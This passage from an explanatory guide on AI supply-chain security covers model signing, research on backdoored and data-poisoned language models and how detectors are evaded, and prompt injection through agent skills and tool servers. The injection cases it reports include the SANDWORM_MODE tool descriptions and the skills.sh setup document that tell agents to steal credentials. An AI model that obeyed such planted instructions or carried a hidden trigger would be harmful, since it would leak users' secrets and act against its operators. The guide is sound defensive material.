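The most widely used model, apart from those made for software tests, was a text classifier called distilbert-student. It appeared in 449 repositories, and other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it. Only four of those had moved to safetensors. A developer who picks one of the other 20 may inherit the unsafe format without having heard of the original.

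The researchers then analysed 1,156 Python files to see how developers load flagged models. None of the recurring patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether its files had changed. When code did contain a condition before loading, it usually checked something practical, such as whether the model had already been downloaded. The researchers also found 554 places where code loaded a flagged model using a method that the model's reported problem could affect. In 553 of them, the code had no safeguard available, didn't request one or switched it off.

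These figures probably overstate the number of dangerous systems. The false-alarm rates show that some flagged models aren't malicious, and some of the code may never run. Recent PyTorch versions also use the restricted loader by default. But the lack of checks is a problem however many models are malicious, because the same code would also load a hijacked one.

### Signing a model

A signature ties a model's files to their publisher, whereas scanners look for signs that the files are malicious. In the position paper *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that open models need the kind of signing that open-source software already uses, partly because an attacker could replace a good model with a malicious one. In their slides, they call signing a first step that provides "a basic notion of integrity".

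The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing models in June 2025, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signing tool computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and tokenizer, and lists the hashes. The publisher signs the list and ships the signature as a separate file. A user's tool recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, so the check fails if either the weights or the chat template has changed.

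Publishers can sign with their own keys or use keyless signing, as LiteLLM has since November. Sigstore, a free service, offers keyless signing for models, and Google (2025) points out that anyone can search Sigstore's public log for signatures on malicious models.

Some large publishers have started to sign their models. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue, and IBM signs its Granite models and tells users which signer identity to expect. But users rarely benefit automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that operators who download models to run on their servers still have to set up signature verification by hand.

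A valid signature is useful only if it comes from the right publisher. The attacker behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have signed every file, and the signatures would have been valid for the attacker's own identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) explains that users have to decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature. They should get the expected identity from the publisher's own website, because an attacker can write anything on a model's page.

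As with packages, a signature doesn't show whether an attacker had already compromised the systems that produced the files. Some publishers also sign only part of what users run. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), an attacker can still change the templates and settings when only the weights are signed, and publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle.

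Many people run quantized models, which store the weights with less precision to save memory. Quantizing changes the files, so the original signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a verifiability gap. Users can quantize the signed original themselves, or they have to trust whoever made the quantized copy.

OpenSSF has proposed that model hubs sign models during upload and show a "signed" status on the page. This would make signatures much more common. But if an attacker hijacked a publisher's account, the hub would presumably sign the attacker's upload too, much as TanStack's build pipeline signed malicious packages.

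### A loading procedure

The developer of the furniture assistant could obtain Larch Chat through the steps below. The order matters because the early steps take little effort and remove most of the risk before the developer opens any file.

1. **Find the repository through the publisher.** Follow the link on the publisher's own website, and compare the account name letter by letter. Ignore download counts, likes and the trending list.
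2. **Choose safetensors and avoid custom code.** If the model needs custom code, look for an alternative first. If there is none, have someone read the code and fix it to the version they read.
3. **Look at the file list before downloading.** Scripts that users are supposed to run and weights files that are far too small are reasons to stop.
4. **Download one exact commit.** Record its identifier and the files' hashes in the bill of materials.
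5. **Check the signature if there is one.** Use the identity that the publisher announced. Without a signature, the hashes show only that the files stay the same from now on.
6. **Scan the whole repository.** Include scripts, configuration and the chat template as well as the weights. Reject or investigate anything the scanner flags.
7. **Load the model in isolation first.** Use a temporary machine with no credentials and no internet access, and watch for attempts to start programs or connect to other computers.
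8. **Copy the approved files to the company's own storage.** The live server should load only from there, after checking the hashes, so that a later change on the hub can't reach it.

In Python, the isolated load would look like this, with the identifier cut short:

```
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "birch-ai/larch-chat",
    revision="b07d…",
    use_safetensors=True,
    trust_remote_code=False)
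```

If Larch Chat existed only as a pickle file, the developer could open it on the isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors and then delete the machine. The new file would contain no pickle commands, but it would not match the publisher's signature. So the developer should check the signature before converting the file and record the new file's hash afterwards.

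## Testing whether a model or its training data was tampered with

A model can pass every step of that loading procedure and still be malicious. If someone had trained Larch Chat's model to approve refunds in response to a secret phrase, scanners would find nothing wrong with its files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls this "model poisoning" and distinguishes it from malware.

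### What a backdoor is

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a definition that fits most of the research. Let V be a rule that checks an input x for the trigger. A model M with a backdoor then behaves like this:

- If V(x) = 0 (no trigger), M(x) is the normal answer.
- If V(x) = 1 (trigger present), M(x) is the attacker's answer.

Models learn such rules imperfectly, so the definition allows a small error rate in each direction. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's answer.

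The trigger can be a topic, a person's name or a writing style, as well as a strange string of characters. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), even fine-tuning a model can be the trigger.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker who poisons training data never touches the model. The attacker publishes or contributes harmful examples, and someone else trains on them.

An attacker can also alter the weights of an existing model and publish the result. In a demonstration described in Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear used ten poisoned examples to fine-tune a model to write code with a serious security flaw. It took about an hour and cost less than $100. Other behaviours need more examples. In *SilentCall* (2026), none of 161 attempts to train hidden tool use into a model with four billion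 parameters reached 90% attack success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

Finally, a developer can inherit a backdoor by fine-tuning a poisoned base model, as Larch Chat's makers did with Larch. The backdoor can stay inactive until the model is fine-tuned. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a research attack on image models. The trigger worked 0.10% of the time before customisation, the same as on a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterwards. Two of the six published defences the researchers tried rated every poisoned model as clean. Developers should therefore test the customised model as well as the one they downloaded.

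### How many poisoned documents it takes

Large models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that, to tamper with a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training text, such as 0.1%. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the number of the attacker's documents matters more than their share.

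Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, were trained on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, so the largest had far more clean text in their training data than the smallest. The rest were smaller models trained on half or twice as much text per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by the increase in perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

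The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. Dividing by the size of the training set gives the poisoned share for the models that received 20 tokens per parameter:

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned share | About one token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
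| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 330,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |

For the largest model, 0.1% of the training data would have been about 155,000 documents of this length. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Anthropic limits the figure of 250 to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

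*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., October 2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining data remains after further training on clean data. It trained models on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program when a prompt contained a trigger. The main trigger was a kind of ordinary file path that could appear in a user's own request. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts with this trigger. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. In a single run with the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, it was 1.4%.

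A few hundred documents are therefore probably too few to plant a reliable backdoor of this kind, at least in small models. But the 92.7% was for a model with four billion parameters, and the same attack reached only 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 13.1% at 600 million. If the trend continues, the largest commercial models would be more vulnerable, though nobody has published a test of the attack on them.

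Attackers also need their documents to survive model makers' filtering of web text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public discussion features on websites as a possible way to plant text and offers a method for estimating how much of it gets through the filters.

### Comparing the model with a trusted copy

If the developer has a trusted copy of the same model, comparing hashes shows whether the files differ. A fine-tuned model always differs from its base, so researchers subtract the base model's weights and study the difference.

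*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) takes the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's, then ranks every token by how strongly that difference acts on it. The method also needs about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model to show what normal differences look like. In tests on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method initially flagged two of six clean models too, but none after a correction. That sample is small, and even a method that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would have a 5% chance of flagging none of six.

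*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on one base model. The best method listed a word related to the backdoor among its first ten words in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice it in the output.

Attackers who know these detection methods can defeat them. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the measurement, it found none of their triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried two ways of hiding backdoors. One evaded the detection methods that compare weights, and the other evaded those that compare internal activity or outputs. No single detection method withstood both, so auditors should use both kinds.

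The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and gets much worse on large, complex ones, as Khilar notes.

Comparing a model with its base model also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model. If Larch is poisoned, the backdoor is in both Larch and Larch Chat, and subtracting one from the other largely cancels it out.

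### Testing behaviour

Ordinary quality tests reveal very little about tampering. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Random testing rarely happens to include the trigger. If a share q of test messages contains it, the chance that n tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

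If one message in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 tests have a 1% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about three million tests. Even when a test includes the trigger, someone has to notice the wrong answer.

Testing works better when the trigger is something that comes up in normal use. The furniture assistant's developer could run the assistant in an isolated copy of the shop's system, with realistic product names, file paths and refund requests. Inputs that only resemble the trigger can also reveal a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that responded to Joe Biden's name and found that it also responded to Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's.

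### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner relies on models memorising some of their training data. It gets the model to repeat fragments of that data, which in a backdoored model often include the poisoned examples. It then tests the fragments for signs of a trigger, such as the model's answers suddenly becoming much less varied. Khilar reports that this approach found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) with no false alarms.

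The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same answer. It also needs the model's files, so customers of a hosted model can't use it. Triggers based on a topic are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about fictional worlds such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the backdoor.

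Another approach looks for the attacker's intended answer instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT, which assumes that a backdoored model, given the first token of that answer, will produce the rest even without the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues tested simpler searches on a collection of about 800 backdoored models. They tried around 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger and ranked them by how often they caused the harmful behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings. This result overstates what a defender could do, because a defender can't be sure that the trigger is on the list. Three methods that had to construct a trigger never found the real one. They found other inputs that made the model misbehave, which is a common source of false alarms. In one model, 97% of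 the random tokens changed the answer.

### Inspecting internal activity

Other methods monitor the model's internal calculations while it answers and flag unusual inputs. They can block an attack in progress, but before the model is in use, they can detect tampering only if a test input happens to contain the trigger.

Several detectors do well on simple triggers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that they scored above 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a more complex trigger, two common detectors did little better than guessing, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect.

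False alarms matter more here because the detector checks every message. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a detector for models that handle images and text. In one task it caught all 500 triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of ordinary ones. At that rate, if the furniture shop received 10,000 messages a day, it would get 260 false alarms a day. In another task the detector caught 92.4% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 9.93% of ordinary ones.

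*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a less compute-intensive check, which measures how well a smaller, trusted model predicts the main model's answer. A sudden disagreement suggests a backdoor. The check can miss a backdoor that both models share, so the two should come from different sources. Most of its false alarms came from ordinary questions with short answers.

| Method | Backdoors or triggers found | False alarms |
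|---|---|---|
| Khilar's weight comparison | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models | None |
| Hughes and colleagues' token search | Ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | Many in easily manipulated models |
| Detector for image-and-text models | 92.4% to 100% of triggered inputs | 2.6% to 9.93% of ordinary inputs |

### Retraining the model

Training a model further on clean data may remove a backdoor that developers haven't found, but results are mixed. Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *BackFlush* (2026) reports a method that cut the attack success rate from at least 95% to below 1% with little loss of quality. But in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor survived three stages of clean training, and Microsoft points to earlier work by Anthropic in which safety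 training also failed to remove backdoors.

Deleting parts of the model is riskier. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the models' attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. The success rate of one type of backdoor attack fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But a backdoor that made answers negative became stronger after heavier cuts, even though the models were almost useless by then.

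Retraining also leaves the developer with no good way to check the result, because measuring attack success requires the trigger.

### The proof that some backdoors can't be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that better tests can't detect every case of tampering. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the amount.

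Formally, honest training produces a model h, and malicious training produces a model g and a key. Given an input, the holder of the key can compute a very similar one for which g gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish g from h.

The first proof applies to any classifier when the defender can only send inputs and see the answers. The altered model checks whether the small details of an input contain a valid digital signature, and changes its answer if they do. Without the key, finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature.

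The second proof applies when the defender can read all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple types of model. The attacker uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers the method needs. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that researchers believe are too hard to solve in practice.

Both proofs assume that these problems really are that hard and that the attacker controls the training or the finished model. The second proof doesn't cover large language models, but Khilar lists later work that extends it to larger image models.

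An attacker who can only poison data has less power, according to Kaneko, because the model has to learn the trigger rule from the poisoned examples. The attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn this way, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn any rule that the model can. Defenders rarely have such examples before an attack, so the result is more useful for blocking further triggers afterwards than for finding the backdoor initially.

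Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that don't depend on detection. A training company could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed program with random numbers it didn't choose. The proof takes much more computing, and it doesn't help a customer who relies on the company to design the training. The user can also add random noise to each input, which can disrupt the attacker's small changes, but only if the user knows roughly how large those changes are. Further training is not a reliable defence, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

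### Signatures, data records and real attacks

Larch Chat's publisher could sign the model without knowing about a backdoor inherited from Larch. For datasets, New Zealand's NCSC recommends using trusted sources and testing outside data on isolated systems. If the risk justifies the cost, developers can train several models on different parts of the data and compare their answers, since a model trained on a poisoned part may answer differently from the others.

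Records of where data came from also help developers exclude doubtful sources before training. The shop's old chats in the furniture assistant's fine-tuning data need particular care because any customer could have written in them. Hundreds of similar messages from a few accounts would be a reason to leave those chats out.

Hu and colleagues think filtering is difficult because a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document, and their poisoned documents read like ordinary text. They recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out. For example, a limit on refunds works whatever the trigger is.

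Researchers made all the backdoored models in these studies, and none of the studies reports a confirmed attack on an organisation through a learned backdoor. Finding a trigger doesn't prove an attack, because some model makers add one as a fingerprint to recognise their own models. For a small developer, the documented attacks through packages and model files are more urgent. Running a backdoor scanner on a downloaded model is still worthwhile if the model will handle money or run commands, but a clean result doesn't justify giving the model fewer restrictions.

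## Connecting agents to skills, tool servers and packages

An AI agent can run its dependencies' code, as an ordinary program does, but it can also act on their documentation. It reads the instructions in a skill and the descriptions of a server's tools, and it may follow them using whatever files, credentials and tools it can reach. An attacker can therefore do harm with a few plain sentences instead of malicious code.

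Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. It works because the model receives the user's request, the skill and any web page it reads as one stream of text, and can't reliably identify which parts it should follow.

### Text as a dependency

A skill is usually a folder with a SKILL.md file, which contains a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and other documents. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, a large public skill hub, in March 2026. Only 44.3% contained code, and the rest were pure text.

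*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious skill that contains no code. The skill summarises spreadsheets, but its last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The furniture assistant's warranty skill could do the same with customers' addresses. The security research group Unit 42 points out that such a skill doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the agent acts through sessions that are already logged in.

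An attacker can exploit a skill even if the skill itself isn't malicious. Suppose a travel skill tells the agent to copy a city name from a web page into a command. If the page contains a command where the city should be, the agent's command line may run it. Li and colleagues tested this attack with a live agent on 200 skills that their scanners had flagged, and the agent ran the planted command in 48.5% of them. In almost all of these cases, the command ran before the skill started, and a flaw in the skill itself played a part in only 5.0%. Most of the fixes therefore belong in the agent software, which should pass values to a skill without sending them through a command line.

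Tool servers have a similar weakness. A server sends the agent a description of each tool, and the agent uses the descriptions to choose a tool. A malicious description can influence the agent even if the agent never uses that tool. If someone else hosts the server, they can change the descriptions at any time.

### SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026

In February 2026 Socket found at least 19 malicious npm packages, several with names resembling those of AI coding tools. The malware, known as SANDWORM_MODE, stole credentials and could spread to other packages. It also installed its own tool server. The Hacker News reports that it added this server to the settings of several assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf. The server offered three harmless-looking tools, each with hidden instructions to read cloud credentials, npm tokens and the keys for logging in to other machines, and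 copy them to a folder for later theft.

Security software has trouble noticing this, because coding assistants read files and run commands all day. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) examined 14 behaviours of the malware. Nine produced a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers. The malware started its main part immediately in build pipelines, but on developers' computers it waited 48 to 96 hours, by which time the logs of the installation might be gone.

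npm has removed all the packages, according to SecurityWeek, but that doesn't undo changes on a victim's machine. Anyone who installed one needs to check the list of tool servers in every assistant as well as replace their credentials.

### The skills.sh campaign, July 2026

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a campaign on skills.sh, a skill hub run by the software company Vercel. On 2 July an attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, along with its skills, to a GitHub account with a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills, which were still harmless, were collecting installs on skills.sh.

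On 11 July the attacker added a setup document with instructions for agents to download and run a credential-stealing program. The skills' install counters already totalled about 46,600 that day, and the leading skill was eighth on the trending list. By 2 August the total had reached 1.7 million. One user can be counted many times in that total, so the number of victims is unknown and could be far lower.

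Anyone who reviewed the skills before 11 July would have found nothing wrong. Even after that date, the main files described ordinary tasks. The malicious command was in the setup document, which the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Many legitimate skills also split their instructions between files so that the agent loads only what it needs. Some of the Paperclip skills contained no command and just referred the agent to another skill.

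The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, and researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, so the delay was in detecting them.

Zenity (2026) reported dozens of other malicious skills, including one that went undetected for several months and had more than 250,000 installs. The company sells security products for agents and announced these findings together with a new scanning service, but much of its report on skills.sh is based on public records, such as code changes on GitHub and archived copies of the trending list.

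Estimates of how common malicious skills are differ widely. In early February 2026, the security company Koi counted 341 among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%. Two weeks later it counted 824 among more than 10,700. Yang and colleagues cite a survey of 98,380 skills that confirmed only 157 as malicious (0.16%). When they rechecked those 157, they judged 95 to be clearly malicious. Some skill authors write dangerous instructions without meaning any harm, so the count depends on how researchers define "malicious".

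### What the skill hubs check

Several hubs now scan skills automatically. Yang and colleagues list the scanners:

| Hub | Scanners |
|---|---|
| ClawHub | Its own rules, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard |
| skillmd.com | Its own rules, Cisco's skill-scanner and SkillSpector |
| skills.sh | Services from Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket |
| skillsmp.com and skills.rest | None |

SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills it checked, which is too many for the advice to be much use. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Cisco's scanner performed best of those used by hubs. It missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. ClawHub had 65,175 skills in June. If 0.16% of them were malicious, this scanner would catch about 99 of those and flag around 11,600 harmless ones.

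Many false alarms came from scanners that flagged any access to credentials, whether or not the skill needed it. In some misses, the scanner detected the malicious instruction but rated it as minor. The researchers did not test the three services on skills.sh, whose code isn't public.

The scanners also disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one of three scanners. This is partly because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal mostly recognises known malware in files, while SkillSpector looks for risky behaviour by the agent.

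*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement on 180 skills. Each scanner flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the human reviewers thought deserved a closer look. The reviewers would also have examined about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. They looked for more than malice, and the sample came from a pool of only 276 skills, so these figures don't measure the share of attacks missed. Users can't rely on each other's feedback instead, since 77.86% of the skills on ClawHub had neither a star nor a comment.

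These studies cover skills, and none tests a registry of tool servers. Scanning a hosted server at publication would provide little assurance anyway, because its owner can change it afterwards.

### How coding assistants bring in bad packages

Coding assistants also install ordinary packages, often because a project's setup instructions list them. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave assistants projects with one harmful detail in the setup files and asked them to install everything. They tested nine combinations of a model and the program that runs its commands, such as Claude Code or Cursor.

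| Harmful detail | Combinations that caught it in at least 90% of runs |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling, such as "tranformers" | 9 of 9 |
| Plausible variant, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core" | 5 of 9 |
| Untrusted registry at an outside address | 3 of 9 |
| Extra registry hidden in the list of requirements | 1 of 9 |
| Version with a publicly known flaw | 0 of 9 |

The assistants were much better at detecting a wrong name than a wrong source. They treated extra registries as normal, perhaps because companies often use them for good reasons.

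The results also depended on the program running the model. Claude Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted registry on the local machine in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 runs in GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the registry was at an outside address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in all ten runs in Copilot CLI but in none in Claude Code. A team that changes either the model or the program should therefore repeat its tests.

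#### Names that models invent

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that a model has invented. Earlier research on models from 2023 and 2024 found that commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended, and open models invented 21.7%.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their answers contained at least one invented name. Commercial models had therefore improved little, while the one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with them. Rates for the newest models may differ.

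Few of these names have become dangerous so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) had been registered roughly six months later, and only one of those was linked to known malware. At these rates, 1,000 answers would include 22 to 34 with an invented name, but on average fewer than one with a name that someone had since registered. An attacker could do much better by choosing from the 104 names that all five models invented. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that registries had already removed for containing malware.

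Churilov tested models that answered from memory. An agent that searches the registry first could avoid many of these mistakes, but the evidence from small models is mixed. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave eight small open models information from the registry, which reduced invented names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language.

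The same study found that mentioning a made-up package in the request raised the rate by up to 45 percentage points. An attacker can exploit this through a skill. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes malicious skills that steer an agent towards a package the attacker has chosen, which may not exist until the attacker registers it.

#### PromptMink

The package in the PromptMink case was real. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, traces it to a code change of 28 February 2026 in openpaw-graveyard, a cryptocurrency trading agent. The change, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author, added @solana-launchpad/sdk, a package with working cryptocurrency functions and no malicious code of its own. That package depended on @validate-sdk/v2, which stole secrets and could give the attackers access to users' wallets.

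Separating the bait from the malware let the attackers keep the bait's reputation. When npm removed an earlier malicious package in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and updated the bait to use it. Pezo counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months, and attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

Pezo suspects that AI agents were the real targets, because the packages' documentation advertised at length how well they worked. The evidence is suggestive but limited. He found two projects that used the bait packages. Both involved AI agents, but a line naming the model as co-author doesn't show whether the person or the model chose the package.

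### Limiting what an agent can install and do

The developer should begin with an approved list of the skills, tool servers and package registries that an agent may use. For the furniture assistant, the list would contain the warranty skill and the payment company's refund server. As with models, each entry should come from a link on the maker's own website. The developer should store the list where the agent can't change it. A program can then compare every assistant's settings with the list. This comparison would have exposed the tool server that SANDWORM_MODE added.

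The next step is to fix the version of everything on the list. For a skill, this means keeping a copy of the whole folder with a hash, including the documents that the agent rarely opens. For a tool server, the developer can save the tool descriptions and have the agent software refuse to connect if they change:

```
warranty-skill 2.1           sha256:5d40…
refund-server descriptions   sha256:c27e…
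```

A user who had copied a Paperclip skill before 11 July and pinned that version would not have received the malicious setup document. But a pinned skill can still download new instructions from the internet, so the developer should reject skills that do this. A matching hash for a server's tool descriptions also doesn't show that the server still behaves the same way.

When a skill or description changes, someone should read the differences in every file before approving the new version. The reviewer should mainly look for new outside addresses, downloaded programs and access to files that the task doesn't need. Most skills are short, so this takes less time than reviewing a package. Zenity's method of running the skill in isolation with fake credentials also helps, but the test has to include the conditions that trigger the attack. For example, an agent that already had Paperclip installed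 might never have opened the malicious document.

Some bad instructions will still get through, so the agent needs its own credentials with as few rights as possible. Bagmar and Saraf note that a coding agent normally inherits everything in the developer's working environment, including cloud credentials. A separate account would keep those credentials out of reach. The furniture assistant's key for the refund server should cap each refund and work only for the order under discussion. Narrow rights sometimes block a legitimate task, and the developer then has to resist giving the agent full access to save time.

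Before an agent installs a package, an ordinary program should check the name, the registry and the version. None of the four agent programs Bagmar and Saraf tested did this automatically, and adding such a check closed most of the gaps. Instructions to the model helped less consistently. Telling it to be careful about names and sources made it much better at detecting hidden registries but no better at detecting versions with known flaws.

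Checking that a package exists is not enough, because an invented name passes as soon as an attacker registers it. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) therefore combines an existence check with a score based on the name and the package's registry data. A waiting period also helps against newly registered names. Neither measure would necessarily have stopped PromptMink, whose bait package was about five months old. To catch it, the program would have needed to look up the indirect dependencies in a database of malicious packages. ReversingLabs, Pezo's company, had been detecting malicious versions of @validate-sdk/v2 since October.

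Finally, a person should approve each new dependency that an agent proposes. Approving every command would be impractical, and people would soon click through the requests without reading them. A request to add a dependency should show the package's age, its source, what else it would install and why the agent proposed it, because a reviewer who sees only a plausible name has little more information than the agent did.

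## Detecting a compromise, containing it and recovering

Suppose the developer of the furniture assistant learns that httplark 0.9.4, the package on line 3 of its bill of materials, steals credentials. The thief would still have every key the malware copied, even after the developer uninstalled the package and went back to an older version.

Teams have to look for signs of a compromise themselves, because nobody can warn every victim. Hudson Rock analysed an archive of 433,909 files after the March attack on LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that many of them contain passwords and cloud keys but no email address, domain or server name to identify the owner. Names can also mislead. One set of files included the email address of a developer at SiriusXM, but a server name in it pointed to a subsidiary, AdsWizz.

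### Signs of a compromise

Malware has to send stolen data somewhere, so unexpected outbound connections are the most general sign of a compromise. For example, the agent-framework malware contacted a service for testing web requests, which would stand out in a build that normally contacts only PyPI and GitHub. The malware in LiteLLM's October release was harder to spot because it sent its data to a "healthcheck" address on a domain that contained LiteLLM's name. Lists of known malicious addresses also go out of date. Mishcon de Reya notes that the Tensorlake malware could look up its current server on the Ethereum blockchain, so the attackers could change servers without publishing a new package.

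These checks require logs that still exist after the attack. If a build machine is deleted after each job, its logs are deleted with it, and the attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October used a third engineer's account to delete the records of the release. Teams should send copies of connection logs and build records to a separate account that the pipeline can't change.

For teams that publish software, a release with no matching source is another sign of compromise. Attackers uploaded three malicious versions of Microsoft's Durable Task package to PyPI within 35 minutes, and StepSecurity found no version label, release or build run for any of them in Microsoft's repository. A program can compare published releases with the repository every few minutes. This check would have missed the TanStack attack, because the malicious releases came from the genuine pipeline.

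New startup files are a third sign. A malicious release of the Python package mrmustard set itself to restart through a task that ran every 15 minutes, a command in the terminal's startup settings and a Python startup file. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online attacks, reported that on Windows the malware in telnyx put a program in the Startup folder under the name of a genuine Microsoft tool, msbuild.exe. The search should also cover the settings of coding assistants, since Akamai found that the TanStack malware added itself to Claude Code's. Finding a file named in a warning is strong evidence of infection, but LiteLLM cautioned after the October attack that not finding one doesn't prove a machine is clean.

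Accounts can also show traces of a compromise. LiteLLM found a user nobody recognised, with an innocuous name, on one of its internal systems. The first Shai-Hulud worm, an ancestor of the Tensorlake malware, published stolen credentials in new public GitHub repositories with "Shai-Hulud" in their names, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported.

### The order of the response

Once the developer has good reason to believe that a machine installed the malicious version, the response has eight steps:

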